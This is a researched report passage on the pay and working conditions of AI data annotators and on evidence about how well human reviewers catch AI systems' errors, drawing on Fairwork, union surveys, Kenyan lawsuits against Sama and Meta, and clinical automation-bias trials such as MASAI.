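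There may be several companies between the developer and the annotator. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the campaign group TechEquity, describes how Google buys work on its AI products from GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some of the raters itself and gets others from at least seven staffing firms. Those firms often hire people as temps, who get no paid holidays, or as contractors, who get no paid time off even when they are ill. Two people rating answers for the same Google product can therefore have different employers and different rights.

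Intermediaries often depend on a few large clients, while the clients can spread their work among many intermediaries. Silva found that a single client sometimes provides between 14 and 48 per cent of an intermediary's revenue. In 2023, American annotators working through Appen on the Google model now called Gemini won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour, after complaints and a campaign that the Alphabet Workers Union supported. The following year Google ended the contract, which had brought in about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue, and Appen cut at least 100 direct employees. Google said it was moving the work to new suppliers to improve efficiency. The timing doesn't show that the pay rise was the reason, but other intermediaries could easily conclude that it was.

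Annotators can also lose work because of a deal between their clients. In June 2025, Meta announced that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, which also labelled data for Meta's competitors. Google, which reportedly accounted for about a fifth of Scale AI's revenue, quickly cut ties with it. A month later, Scale AI said it would cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. The company told SOMO that it remains independent and that no evidence links Meta's investment to its crowdworkers' earnings or opportunities.

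Google and Meta have both argued in court that the intermediary is responsible for the workers. This may well be right about who signed the employment contract, but it leaves out the client's power to set the price of the work and to end it at short notice. An intermediary with one dominant client can hardly resist that power.

Developers have some procedures for checking suppliers. Amazon told SOMO that its standards require every supplier to maintain safe working conditions and treat workers with dignity, Google has guidelines on buying data work ethically, and Microsoft has studied the human rights risks in its AI supply chain. Silva could not tell whether these measures work, because the companies publish so little about their suppliers. Amazon also recommends labelling companies to customers of its cloud service. In its promotional material, Amazon says it screens these companies for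 cybersecurity and non-disclosure agreements, among other things, but doesn't mention working conditions.

### Three studies of working conditions

Much of the evidence on pay and conditions comes from three studies that asked workers about their experiences. Two are by Fairwork, a research project based at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center. *Cloudwork Ratings 2025* (Fairwork, 2025) scored each of 16 online work platforms out of 10, and a separate report (Fairwork, 2025) examined Sama's operations in Kenya and Uganda. For the third study, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed workers in the United States.

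| Study | Workers who took part | How researchers found them | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwork, on platforms | 776 people in 100 countries, from February 2024 to January 2025 | Mostly through the platforms themselves | Not representative; some platforms offer translation or freelance work rather than annotation |
| Fairwork, on Sama | 32 people, mainly current or recent workers | Unions, worker organisations, other contacts and a call on social media | Not representative; Sama did not grant access to its sites or approve a survey of all staff |
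| AWU-CWA and TechEquity, on the United States | 160 people, 15 of whom also gave interviews, from April to July 2025 | Social media and worker networks | Volunteers; includes some content moderators and writers |

Fairwork also examined company documents and questioned managers, so its scores don't rest on workers' accounts alone. It gives a point only when it finds enough evidence that a company meets a standard, so a missing point doesn't prove a breach. AWU-CWA represents some of the people it surveyed and campaigns on their behalf, and people with complaints may have been more willing to answer. The American percentages are therefore better evidence that a problem exists than of how common it is among all annotators.

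### Pay and unpaid time

Workers in the American survey reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which would come to $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly for food or medical care. More than half had another job, so their total incomes may have been higher.

Unpaid waiting can make the hourly rate misleading. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone who works 29 hours a week at $15 an hour earns $435. If she also waits three unpaid hours, her real rate falls to $13.59, below the $13.75 minimum wage that applied in Missouri at the time. With eight unpaid hours, it falls to $11.76.

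Qualifying for work can take unpaid time too. Just over half of respondents said they received no pay for qualifying tests, and about a quarter said they received none for training. One person who had worked for several platforms described passing unpaid tests for tasks that never arrived.

Fairwork found evidence that only four of the 16 platforms made sure most workers earned at least their local minimum wage. Appen, Clickworker, Amazon Mechanical Turk and Remotasks, which Scale AI owns, were not among the four. Appen scored 3 out of 10 overall, Remotasks 2, Clickworker 1 and Mechanical Turk 0. OpenAI had hired some of InstructGPT's annotators through Upwork, which scored 1, and Anthropic had used Mechanical Turk for its 2022 assistant. The scores are for 2025, so we can't use them to work out what either group of annotators earned.

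Two of the companies disputed or qualified these findings in their replies to SOMO. Appen said it had since introduced rates that pay every contributor at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Scale AI called parts of Fairwork's assessment "overly subjective" and said its safeguards keep earnings at or above local minimum wages. Workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving cars through Scale AI had told the news site Equal Times in 2025 that they earned less than the legal minimum. Scale AI's and the workers' accounts could both be true of different workers or periods, but only Scale AI has the records needed to check.

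At Sama, the main dispute was about the living wage, the amount a worker needs for a basic but decent standard of living. Fairwork confirmed that Sama paid above the legal minimum and on time. In August 2025, Sama raised its lowest salary in Kenya by about 2 per cent, to 30,805 shillings a month, or roughly $238. The company said it based its pay on the Anker methodology, an established way of calculating a living wage, but Fairwork found that Sama had left dependants out of the cost of food, which is usually the largest expense in a poor household.

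Sama's workers also told Fairwork that correcting rejected tasks, attending compulsory meetings and going to wellness sessions could fall outside their paid hours. After Fairwork raised this, Sama changed its overtime policy to count all of these as working time.

### Short contracts, targets and suspensions

Sama employed its annotators on fixed-term contracts and, as of October 2025, gave none of them a permanent contract, even after several years. Between contracts it could put them on "the bench", where they waited without wages or benefits to learn whether it would hire them again. Workers told Fairwork that fear of being benched made them work longer hours and keep quiet about problems.

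Fairwork gave Sama 5 out of 10 in 2023 but only 3 in 2025. The lower score doesn't mean that conditions got worse. In 2023, Fairwork awarded points partly for 24 changes that Sama had promised. In 2025, it counted only promises that had led to concrete improvements, and it lacked evidence that Sama had kept seven of the 24. Sama's contracts had become clearer and now lasted as long as the projects they covered. Sama also made or promised another 22 changes during the second assessment, including a safeguard to stop complaints from affecting contract renewals.

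In 2023, the company stopped using software that monitored workers' screens, but workers still described close supervision. One told Fairwork that managers even controlled visits to the toilet. Arends (2026) interviewed a Sama annotator, identified as Grace, for *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*. Grace worked from 10 pm to 6 am on data for Meta. She said Sama's software tracked her attendance while a separate Meta system recorded her productivity and bathroom breaks.

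Many American annotators have an "average estimated time" for each task. A TELUS worker described having five paid minutes to check a video that could be three hours long. He said that if he took ten minutes, he was paid for only five. Other workers described tasks that expired when the time ran out and paid nothing.

Companies may also suspend people whose results fall below a target. Thirty-one per cent of respondents had been suspended, and 88 per cent of those received no pay while suspended. A former worker on Outlier, another platform that Scale AI owns, lost access to work for three months and got what looked like an automated reply when they asked why. A manager who knew them eventually restored the account. The worker concluded that an automatic flag had caused the suspension and that nobody had checked it.

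Some people still prefer this work to the alternatives. In the American survey, workers valued being able to work from home, choose their hours and take breaks. About a third had a disability, and others were looking after children. Many said they wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved.

### Disturbing material

Annotators sometimes have to look at violent or sexual material so that a model can learn to recognise or avoid it. Content moderators see such material because they decide whether users' posts should stay on a social media platform. The two jobs can be similarly distressing, and the same intermediary may supply workers for both, but the best-known lawsuits concern moderators and can't be used to estimate how often annotation causes illness.

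In the American survey, which included some moderators, 70 per cent of respondents said their employers had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11 per cent said they would lose their jobs if they refused to sign. Opting out could also cost workers income. One TELUS worker, who described seeing videos of people dying and of animal cruelty, said there might be no other tasks available.

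Sixty-two per cent of respondents said their employers offered no mental health support. About a fifth had access to online therapy, but only 1 per cent had a limit on the time they spent with sensitive content. Several described exhaustion or damaged relationships. These accounts justify further investigation, but the survey did not compare respondents' health with that of similar people in other jobs.

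Ordinary data can also be disturbing. HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) summarises an investigation by two Swedish newspapers and the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa into Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. The article reports that Sama's annotators in Nairobi had to view footage of bank card details, pornography, conversations about crime and people using the bathroom. A warning about violent content would not prepare annotators for this, and the people in the footage may not have known that annotators would see it.

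### Specialists

Developers increasingly want expert judgement, so intermediaries have recruited people with advanced degrees. In the American survey, independent contractors reported a median of about $20.50 an hour, compared with $14.60 for part-time employees. But American contractors have no legal right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or compensation for injuries at work, and their higher rate has to cover unpaid waiting and gaps between projects.

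Some specialists complained that nobody used their expertise. One worker with a PhD said the company had looked for people who knew particular areas of biology, then given them mostly the same tasks as people without advanced degrees. Another, a business expert working on Outlier, said that someone without the relevant knowledge had marked down their answer. The worker could appeal, but managers often advised people instead to complete more tasks to raise their average score.

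An arrangement like this defeats the purpose of seeking expert evidence about whether an answer is correct, because a reviewer who knows less can overrule the expert. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent specialists from describing their work to their next employer.

The opposite problem arises when non-specialists have to judge specialist answers. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google had encouraged raters to skip material they lacked the expertise to assess, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater could then approve the clear writing in an answer about a drug without knowing that the dose was dangerous. Unless the dataset records which parts she judged, the developer may take her rating as approval of the whole answer.

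### The rise and fall of Sama

Sama, a San Francisco company with offices in East Africa, presented itself as an ethical employer that brought digital work to people with few other opportunities. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in January 2023 that Sama had paid Kenyan annotators between about $1.32 and $2 an hour to label text for OpenAI. The text included descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture, and OpenAI wanted the labels for a tool that would detect such material. Some workers said the job had left them mentally scarred. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax and had access to counselling. Sama ended its work for OpenAI in early 2022, months earlier than planned.

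The lawsuits in Kenya concerned a different part of Sama's business, content moderation for Facebook. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Meta in 2022. According to The Standard's *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* (2026), he accused them of misrepresenting the job and neglecting moderators' mental health. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it because it was a foreign company. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument and allowed the case to continue.

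About 200 former moderators also sued in 2023 and are seeking $1.6 billion in compensation, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). They described spending hours at a time watching videos of child abuse and of women being killed, without enough access to counsellors. Sama said it had paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Meta said it required its contractors to pay above the industry standard in each market and to provide trained support on site.

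Sama stopped moderating content in March 2023 but continued to label data for Meta, including footage from its smart glasses. On 16 April 2026, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 workers in Nairobi because Meta was ending a major contract. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026) reports that Sama had tried and failed to save the jobs by negotiating with Meta. A senior Sama manager said that "client programmes evolve" and that the company would offer counselling and help with the transition.

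Workers had a different explanation for why Meta ended the contract. Grace told Arends that Sama had blamed the Swedish newspapers' report about the glasses. On the night it appeared, she said, Meta removed all the tasks from the workers' queues. The company then began looking for people who might have spoken to the journalists, and threatened to deal with anyone it found. On 31 March, about two weeks before Sama announced the redundancies, Kenya's data protection authority confirmed that it was investigating the glasses. This makes the workers' explanation plausible, but it doesn't establish why Meta ended the contract.

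On 9 November 2026, Time (2026) reported that Sama was going into liquidation. The dispute over moderation was still going on eight days later, when *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) described moderators' claims that the work had harmed them. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports on another suit against Meta and Sama's Kenyan company, in which one worker accuses them of abuse and intimidation.

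The liquidation could make it harder for moderators to collect any compensation a court orders Sama to pay, which makes the ruling that they can sue Meta in Kenya more important. The liquidation also weakens the case for relying on reforms at individual suppliers. Fairwork's assessments led Sama to change its rules on overtime, leave and harassment, but those rules don't apply when a client moves the work to another company. Fairwork now offers a certification scheme under which developers are asked to write labour standards into their contracts with suppliers, so that a new supplier would have to meet them too.

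### Do poor conditions produce poor labels?

An annotator with too little time will probably make more mistakes. Suppose she has five minutes to judge a benefits chatbot's answer about rent arrears. She may be able to tell whether it is polite, but not have time to look up the deadline it gives. If the answer sounds confident, she will probably approve it.

The American survey supports this, but only with workers' opinions. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents had estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of them said the times were often too short for accurate work. More than 60 per cent passed on or skipped tasks for this reason at least occasionally. More than four in five sometimes felt they had too little training for the tasks they were given. One fact-checker guessed that bad instructions caused three-quarters of all poor or unusable work. The survey did not compare anyone's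 labels with correct answers, so it does not show how many errors these conditions caused.

Better pay alone might not improve accuracy. In a 2009 experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, Mechanical Turk workers who earned more for putting traffic photographs in order completed more tasks but were no more accurate. The job was short and simple, and the result is weak evidence of how accuracy changes when annotators can pay their rent or no longer fear being suspended. Giving people more time also has limits, as Saunders and colleagues found when people checked AI summaries.

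The way a company pays can also distort the results. A former Outlier worker described tasks in which people had two hours to provoke an AI system into bad behaviour and earned nothing if they failed. This rewards testers for using the easiest trick they know or exaggerating a minor fault, and discourages them from trying the difficult attacks that developers most need to know about. Testers also earn nothing for establishing that a model resists a dangerous request, although that finding is useful.

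Fear of suspension may similarly reduce disagreement. In the American survey, 86 per cent of respondents said their employers' performance measures were somewhat or very unclear. An annotator who doesn't know why a company rejected her last answer may try to guess what it wants instead of giving her own judgement. Her labels would then match other annotators' more closely, which the developer could take as a sign of quality. But if the developer wanted to find out what the public thinks, the data would be worse than if she had openly disagreed.

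There is little evidence on how much these conditions affect labels, but workers' testimony suggests what to test. A developer could test much of this without much difficulty. It could randomly give some annotators more time, guaranteed hourly pay or protection from suspension, and compare their labels with those of other annotators on answers that experts have checked. It could also put a deliberate mistake in the guidelines and see which group reports it.

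### Who reports a problem?

There is more direct evidence that conditions discourage complaints. Sama's workers told Fairwork that they feared losing their jobs if they spoke up, and one said that freedom of speech existed "on paper but not in practice". By 2025, Sama had a whistleblowing channel and a policy on freedom of association, but no independent body represented its workers. The workers interviewed complained mostly about pay and hours. An annotator who is afraid to mention unpaid overtime may also hesitate to say that a guideline is dangerous, though Fairwork did not examine that.

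The smart glasses case shows why it matters whether annotators can speak up. Annotators in Nairobi knew they were seeing strangers' intimate moments, while users had little information about what happened to their recordings. The public learned of this from journalists, and Grace's account suggests that the company first responded by looking for the journalists' source. An annotator who saw that search would have good reason not to report the next problem.

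GlobalLogic may also have punished workers for complaining. Silva cites press reports from September 2025 that workers improving Gemini and Google's AI search features lost their jobs after complaining about pay and conditions. The order of events alone does not prove that GlobalLogic dismissed them for complaining, since companies also cut staff when projects end or clients demand savings. But annotators who kept their jobs could not easily tell why their colleagues had lost theirs, and may have stopped complaining either way.

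Confidentiality agreements add to the risk. Developers have legitimate reasons to keep unreleased products and users' data secret, but if an agreement doesn't clearly allow annotators to report illegal or dangerous practices, they may assume that it forbids doing so. AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that companies should let workers organise without fear of breaching such agreements. A union could pass on a complaint without revealing who made it. In January 2026, workers at the Dublin offices of Covalen, which provides AI training and other services to Meta, went on strike for union recognition and better pay.

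### New rules for platform work

The European Union's Platform Work Directive addresses several problems that crowdworkers describe. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers people who work in the EU through a digital platform, wherever the platform has its headquarters. If the facts show that a platform controls and directs someone's work, the law will presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

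The directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons and, if she asks for a review, reply within two weeks. These rules protect the genuinely self-employed as well as employees. If these rules had applied to the suspended Outlier worker, the platform could not lawfully have left the decision to an automatic flag, and the worker would not have needed a sympathetic manager to get an explanation.

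A person who approves every suspension without reading the file would still be a poor safeguard. The directive therefore requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and to give those staff the training and authority to overrule a decision. It also protects them from dismissal or other punishment for doing so. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these rules are meant to give reviewers both causal power and the knowledge to use it well. The directive does not require platforms to allow enough time for each annotation task.

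The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted Convention No. 193 on platform work on 12 June 2026. Before its adoption, Silva argued that such a treaty could set minimum standards for people who do AI data work through platforms, including those outside Europe. But an ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it. Conventions normally come into force a year after two countries ratify them, so this one is unlikely to apply anywhere before mid-2027.

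Neither measure is aimed at people like Sama's annotators, who worked in an office for an outsourcing firm. Such annotators depend mainly on national employment law, which governments can weaken to attract business. Fairwork reported in 2025 that Kenya's parliament was considering a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for violations of labour and human rights. Thirty-five workers had gone to court to challenge the bill.

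## How often do human reviewers catch an AI system's errors?

A model could still make mistakes even if its annotators had better conditions, so many organisations also have a reviewer check its outputs before they take effect. The reviewer may miss a mistake or replace a correct output with a wrong one. We have to count both kinds of error to know whether review improves decisions.

### A careful reviewer who adds errors

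Suppose the model in the benefits office sorts 10,000 claims into suspect and ordinary and gets 100 of them wrong. A caseworker reviews them all and corrects 50 of the mistakes, but she also overturns 2 per cent of the 9,900 correct results, which adds 198 new errors. With the 50 mistakes she missed, that makes 248 errors, compared with 100 if she had approved everything without reading it.

Her detection rate, the share of wrong results she corrects, is 50 per cent. Her false override rate, the share of correct results she overturns, is only 2 per cent, but it applies to 99 times as many claims. If $e$ is the share of results the model gets wrong, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false override rate, the share of wrong results after review is

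$$e(1-d) + (1-e)f$$

This is lower than $e$ only if $ed$ is greater than $(1-e)f$. With this caseworker, review reduces the number of errors only if the model is wrong more than about 3.8 per cent of the time.

| Model's error rate | Model's errors | Errors she corrects | Correct results she overturns | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 198 | 248 |
| 5% | 500 | 250 | 190 | 440 |
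| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 680 |

The reviewer is equally careful in every row. If the office replaces a model that is wrong 10 per cent of the time with one that is wrong 1 per cent of the time and does not change the review process, she goes from preventing 320 errors to adding 148.

Some errors do more harm than others. A wrongly stopped payment may cause a family to lose its home, while a wrongly cleared flag costs the city some money. In the first row, review prevents as much harm as it causes if each mistake the caseworker corrects would have done about four times as much harm as each one she introduces.

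The office's records wouldn't show any of this. They would show that she overturned 248 results, which looks diligent, but only about one in five of those changes was right. (This total matches the number of remaining errors only because she caught exactly half of the model's mistakes.)

Human reviewers may catch a smaller share of an AI system's errors as those errors become rarer. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did.

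### Better than the person or better than the machine?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. These gave 370 comparisons of people, AI systems and the two together on the same task. They expressed each difference as Hedges' $g$, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. Researchers usually call a $g$ of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

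People working with an AI system did better than people working alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than either the people alone or the AI system alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

Comparing people who use an AI system with people working alone shows whether the AI helps the person. For review to work as a safeguard, the person has to improve on the AI's answers. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent of the time with an AI system's predictions. The system was right 73 per cent of the time by itself, so their involvement made the final answers less accurate.

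In a version of the same experiment that used pictures of birds, the AI system was again 73 per cent accurate. People were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the system. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine. Their averages fit this explanation. The combination beat both people and AI alone by 0.46 when people were the better of the two, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. This shortfall is the most worrying result for anyone relying on review, because it means that, on average, those systems did worse with human supervision than without it.

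In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the benefits caseworker does. Combining people with AI reduced performance most clearly on tasks where people chose between set options ($g = -0.27$). Performance improved on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image ($g = 0.19$), though this could be chance.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. For an update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images, and extract their data. The agents collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The researchers checked only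 30 papers themselves at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong, but the results showed the same pattern as before in an almost entirely new set of studies.

Results varied greatly between experiments in both analyses. An average score is also a poor measure of safety, because a reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy might still stop the one decision in a thousand that would do serious damage.

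### When the suggestion is wrong

Researchers can measure how reviewers handle a system's mistakes by planting errors for them to review. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing a rating that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

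| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall, with 12 wrong suggestions in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column is a weighted average of the other two. A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70 per cent of the time, and only the very experienced group did that well.

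We can't infer from these figures how often radiologists miss AI errors in a real clinic. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not compare these readings with readings made without AI, so we don't know how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, adds that the system made far more errors than systems in clinical use do, and that no patient's care depended on the readings.

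A later study used a commercial AI tool and did include unaided readings. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten mammogram readers interpret 60 cases without the tool and again six weeks later with it. On 14 cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent to 39 per cent when they used it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked slightly less at those images.

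But the tool's false alarms didn't mislead the readers, who correctly cleared 39 per cent of the healthy cases it had marked, compared with 21 per cent of the same cases unaided. The study was small and deliberately filled with AI errors, but it suggests that a missing warning can do more damage than a false one. A caseworker in the benefits office might similarly read a claim less carefully because the model hasn't flagged it.

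Experience protected readers more in another small study, which used brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes how nine readers responded when an AI system wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of these scans as unremarkable without the system, but only 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable both with and without it.

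### Doctors and language models

A language model can suggest a whole diagnosis with fluent reasons, which takes longer to check than a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

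The doctors who received the altered advice scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. This is an average across all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT. Training didn't prevent the harm, but the trial can't show whether it reduced it because, as Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group.

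Doctors may also fail to benefit from good advice. In an earlier trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

### Reviewing a discriminatory system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people overseeing an AI system correct its discrimination. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were about equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. When they overrode a recommendation, their own biases could affect the decision.

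As with Amsterdam's welfare model, the bias may be visible only in totals across many cases, so employers who want reviewers to notice discrimination have to give them those totals as well as the individual files.

### Why reviewers miss errors

One reviewer may trust the machine too much while another is simply tired, and a remedy for one won't necessarily help the other.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) illustrates automation bias with the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision between custody and rehabilitation, but frequently followed the tool. That doesn't prove bias, since following a tool is sensible if it is usually right.

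Some reviewers approve results they privately doubt. The EDPS notes that they may fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves to have been right. The office's records don't distinguish these reviewers from those who trust the system too much. Training on the system's weaknesses would do little for reviewers who already have doubts, but a promise that managers won't punish reasonable overrides might help them.

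Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, whoever suggested it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whichever source was named. If anchoring is the problem, reminding reviewers that machines make mistakes may not help much, because they have already seen the wrong answer.

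Vigilance falls when people watch for something that seldom happens. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where little changes. Checking decisions or approving an AI agent's actions is more active than watching a display, but it can also wear people out. Faas and colleagues gave participants in four workshops 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check them all, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline marks.

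Even an alert reviewer can miss an error if she lacks independent information. A caseworker who sees only the wrong income record behind a flag has no reason to clear it, so she needs to be able to phone the claimant or ask for a payslip. Clinicians had a similar problem with the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw these alerts one patient at a time, so they could not work out either figure.

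Finally, reviewers can lose the skill they need to disagree with the machine. Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work that keeps people in practice, but still relies on them when something unusual goes wrong. The best-known evidence of this in medical AI comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that marks possible adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The researchers looked at 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

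Nobody randomly assigned the doctors or patients, so the fall could be due to different patients, the season or some other change at the centres. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss lasts. Sánchez cites a randomised trial with 685 patients in which similar software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. A hospital could therefore find more adenomas on most days but fewer when the software is down. Any loss of skill also matters while the software is working, because it makes a reviewer less able to spot what the software has missed.

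### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence for combining people and AI comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

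AI-supported screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard screening. Both correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The true effect could plausibly range from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more, which met the trial's aim of ruling out a 20 per cent increase. Radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do, according to Sánchez.

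The AI changed how the radiologists divided their work by giving each examination a score from 1 to 10. It also marked suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. A person therefore read every mammogram. About 90 per cent went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

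This arrangement directs extra attention to the images most likely to show cancer. In Norwegian screening data, the version of the AI that MASAI used gave its top score to 87 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected. If 6 women in 1,000 have a detectable cancer and a tenth of examinations get the top score, about 5 in 100 top-scoring examinations would show cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the others.

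Being able to check a marked area quickly by looking at it probably also helps radiologists, whereas checking a suggested diagnosis may require a doctor to do most of the diagnostic work herself. Sánchez offers this as a possible reason why AI has helped doctors find cancers and adenomas but did not clearly improve their reasoning in Goh and colleagues' trial. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

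However, MASAI had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it shows that the AI helped radiologists but not how many of the AI's errors they corrected. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to measuring this. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with the AI detected 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, while the AI alone detected 2 per cent fewer. The radiologist therefore seems to have helped, although the margins of error overlap. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD did not see the AI's results when they read the images, so its mistakes could not influence their first judgement.

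MASAI used one AI system in one country's screening programme. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many women received treatment for cancers that would never have harmed them. Non-randomised studies elsewhere also had favourable results. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Denmark's programme detected more cancers after it introduced AI, and false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent.

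The benefits office could divide the work the same way, using its model to choose which claims get a second caseworker. But it would have more trouble telling whether the change had worked. Biopsies and later diagnoses eventually show which women had cancer, whereas the office may never learn that someone it refused was entitled to help.

### Do the remedies work?

One possible remedy for errors caused by anchoring is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's suggestion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this with 70 doctors in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). Some doctors saw GPT-4's analysis of a case first, while others answered before seeing it and could then revise their answer. Doctors using only conventional resources scored 75 per cent. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85 per cent and those who answered first scored 82 per cent,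 a difference that could be due to chance. On final diagnoses and next steps, those who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

The trial doesn't show that seeing the AI's answer first is safer, because the researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice and so mostly measured how well doctors used good advice. When the doctor answered first, the AI read that answer before giving its own, and seems to have anchored on it. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. A better test would include some wrong advice, and would hide the doctor's answer from the AI as well as the AI's from the doctor.

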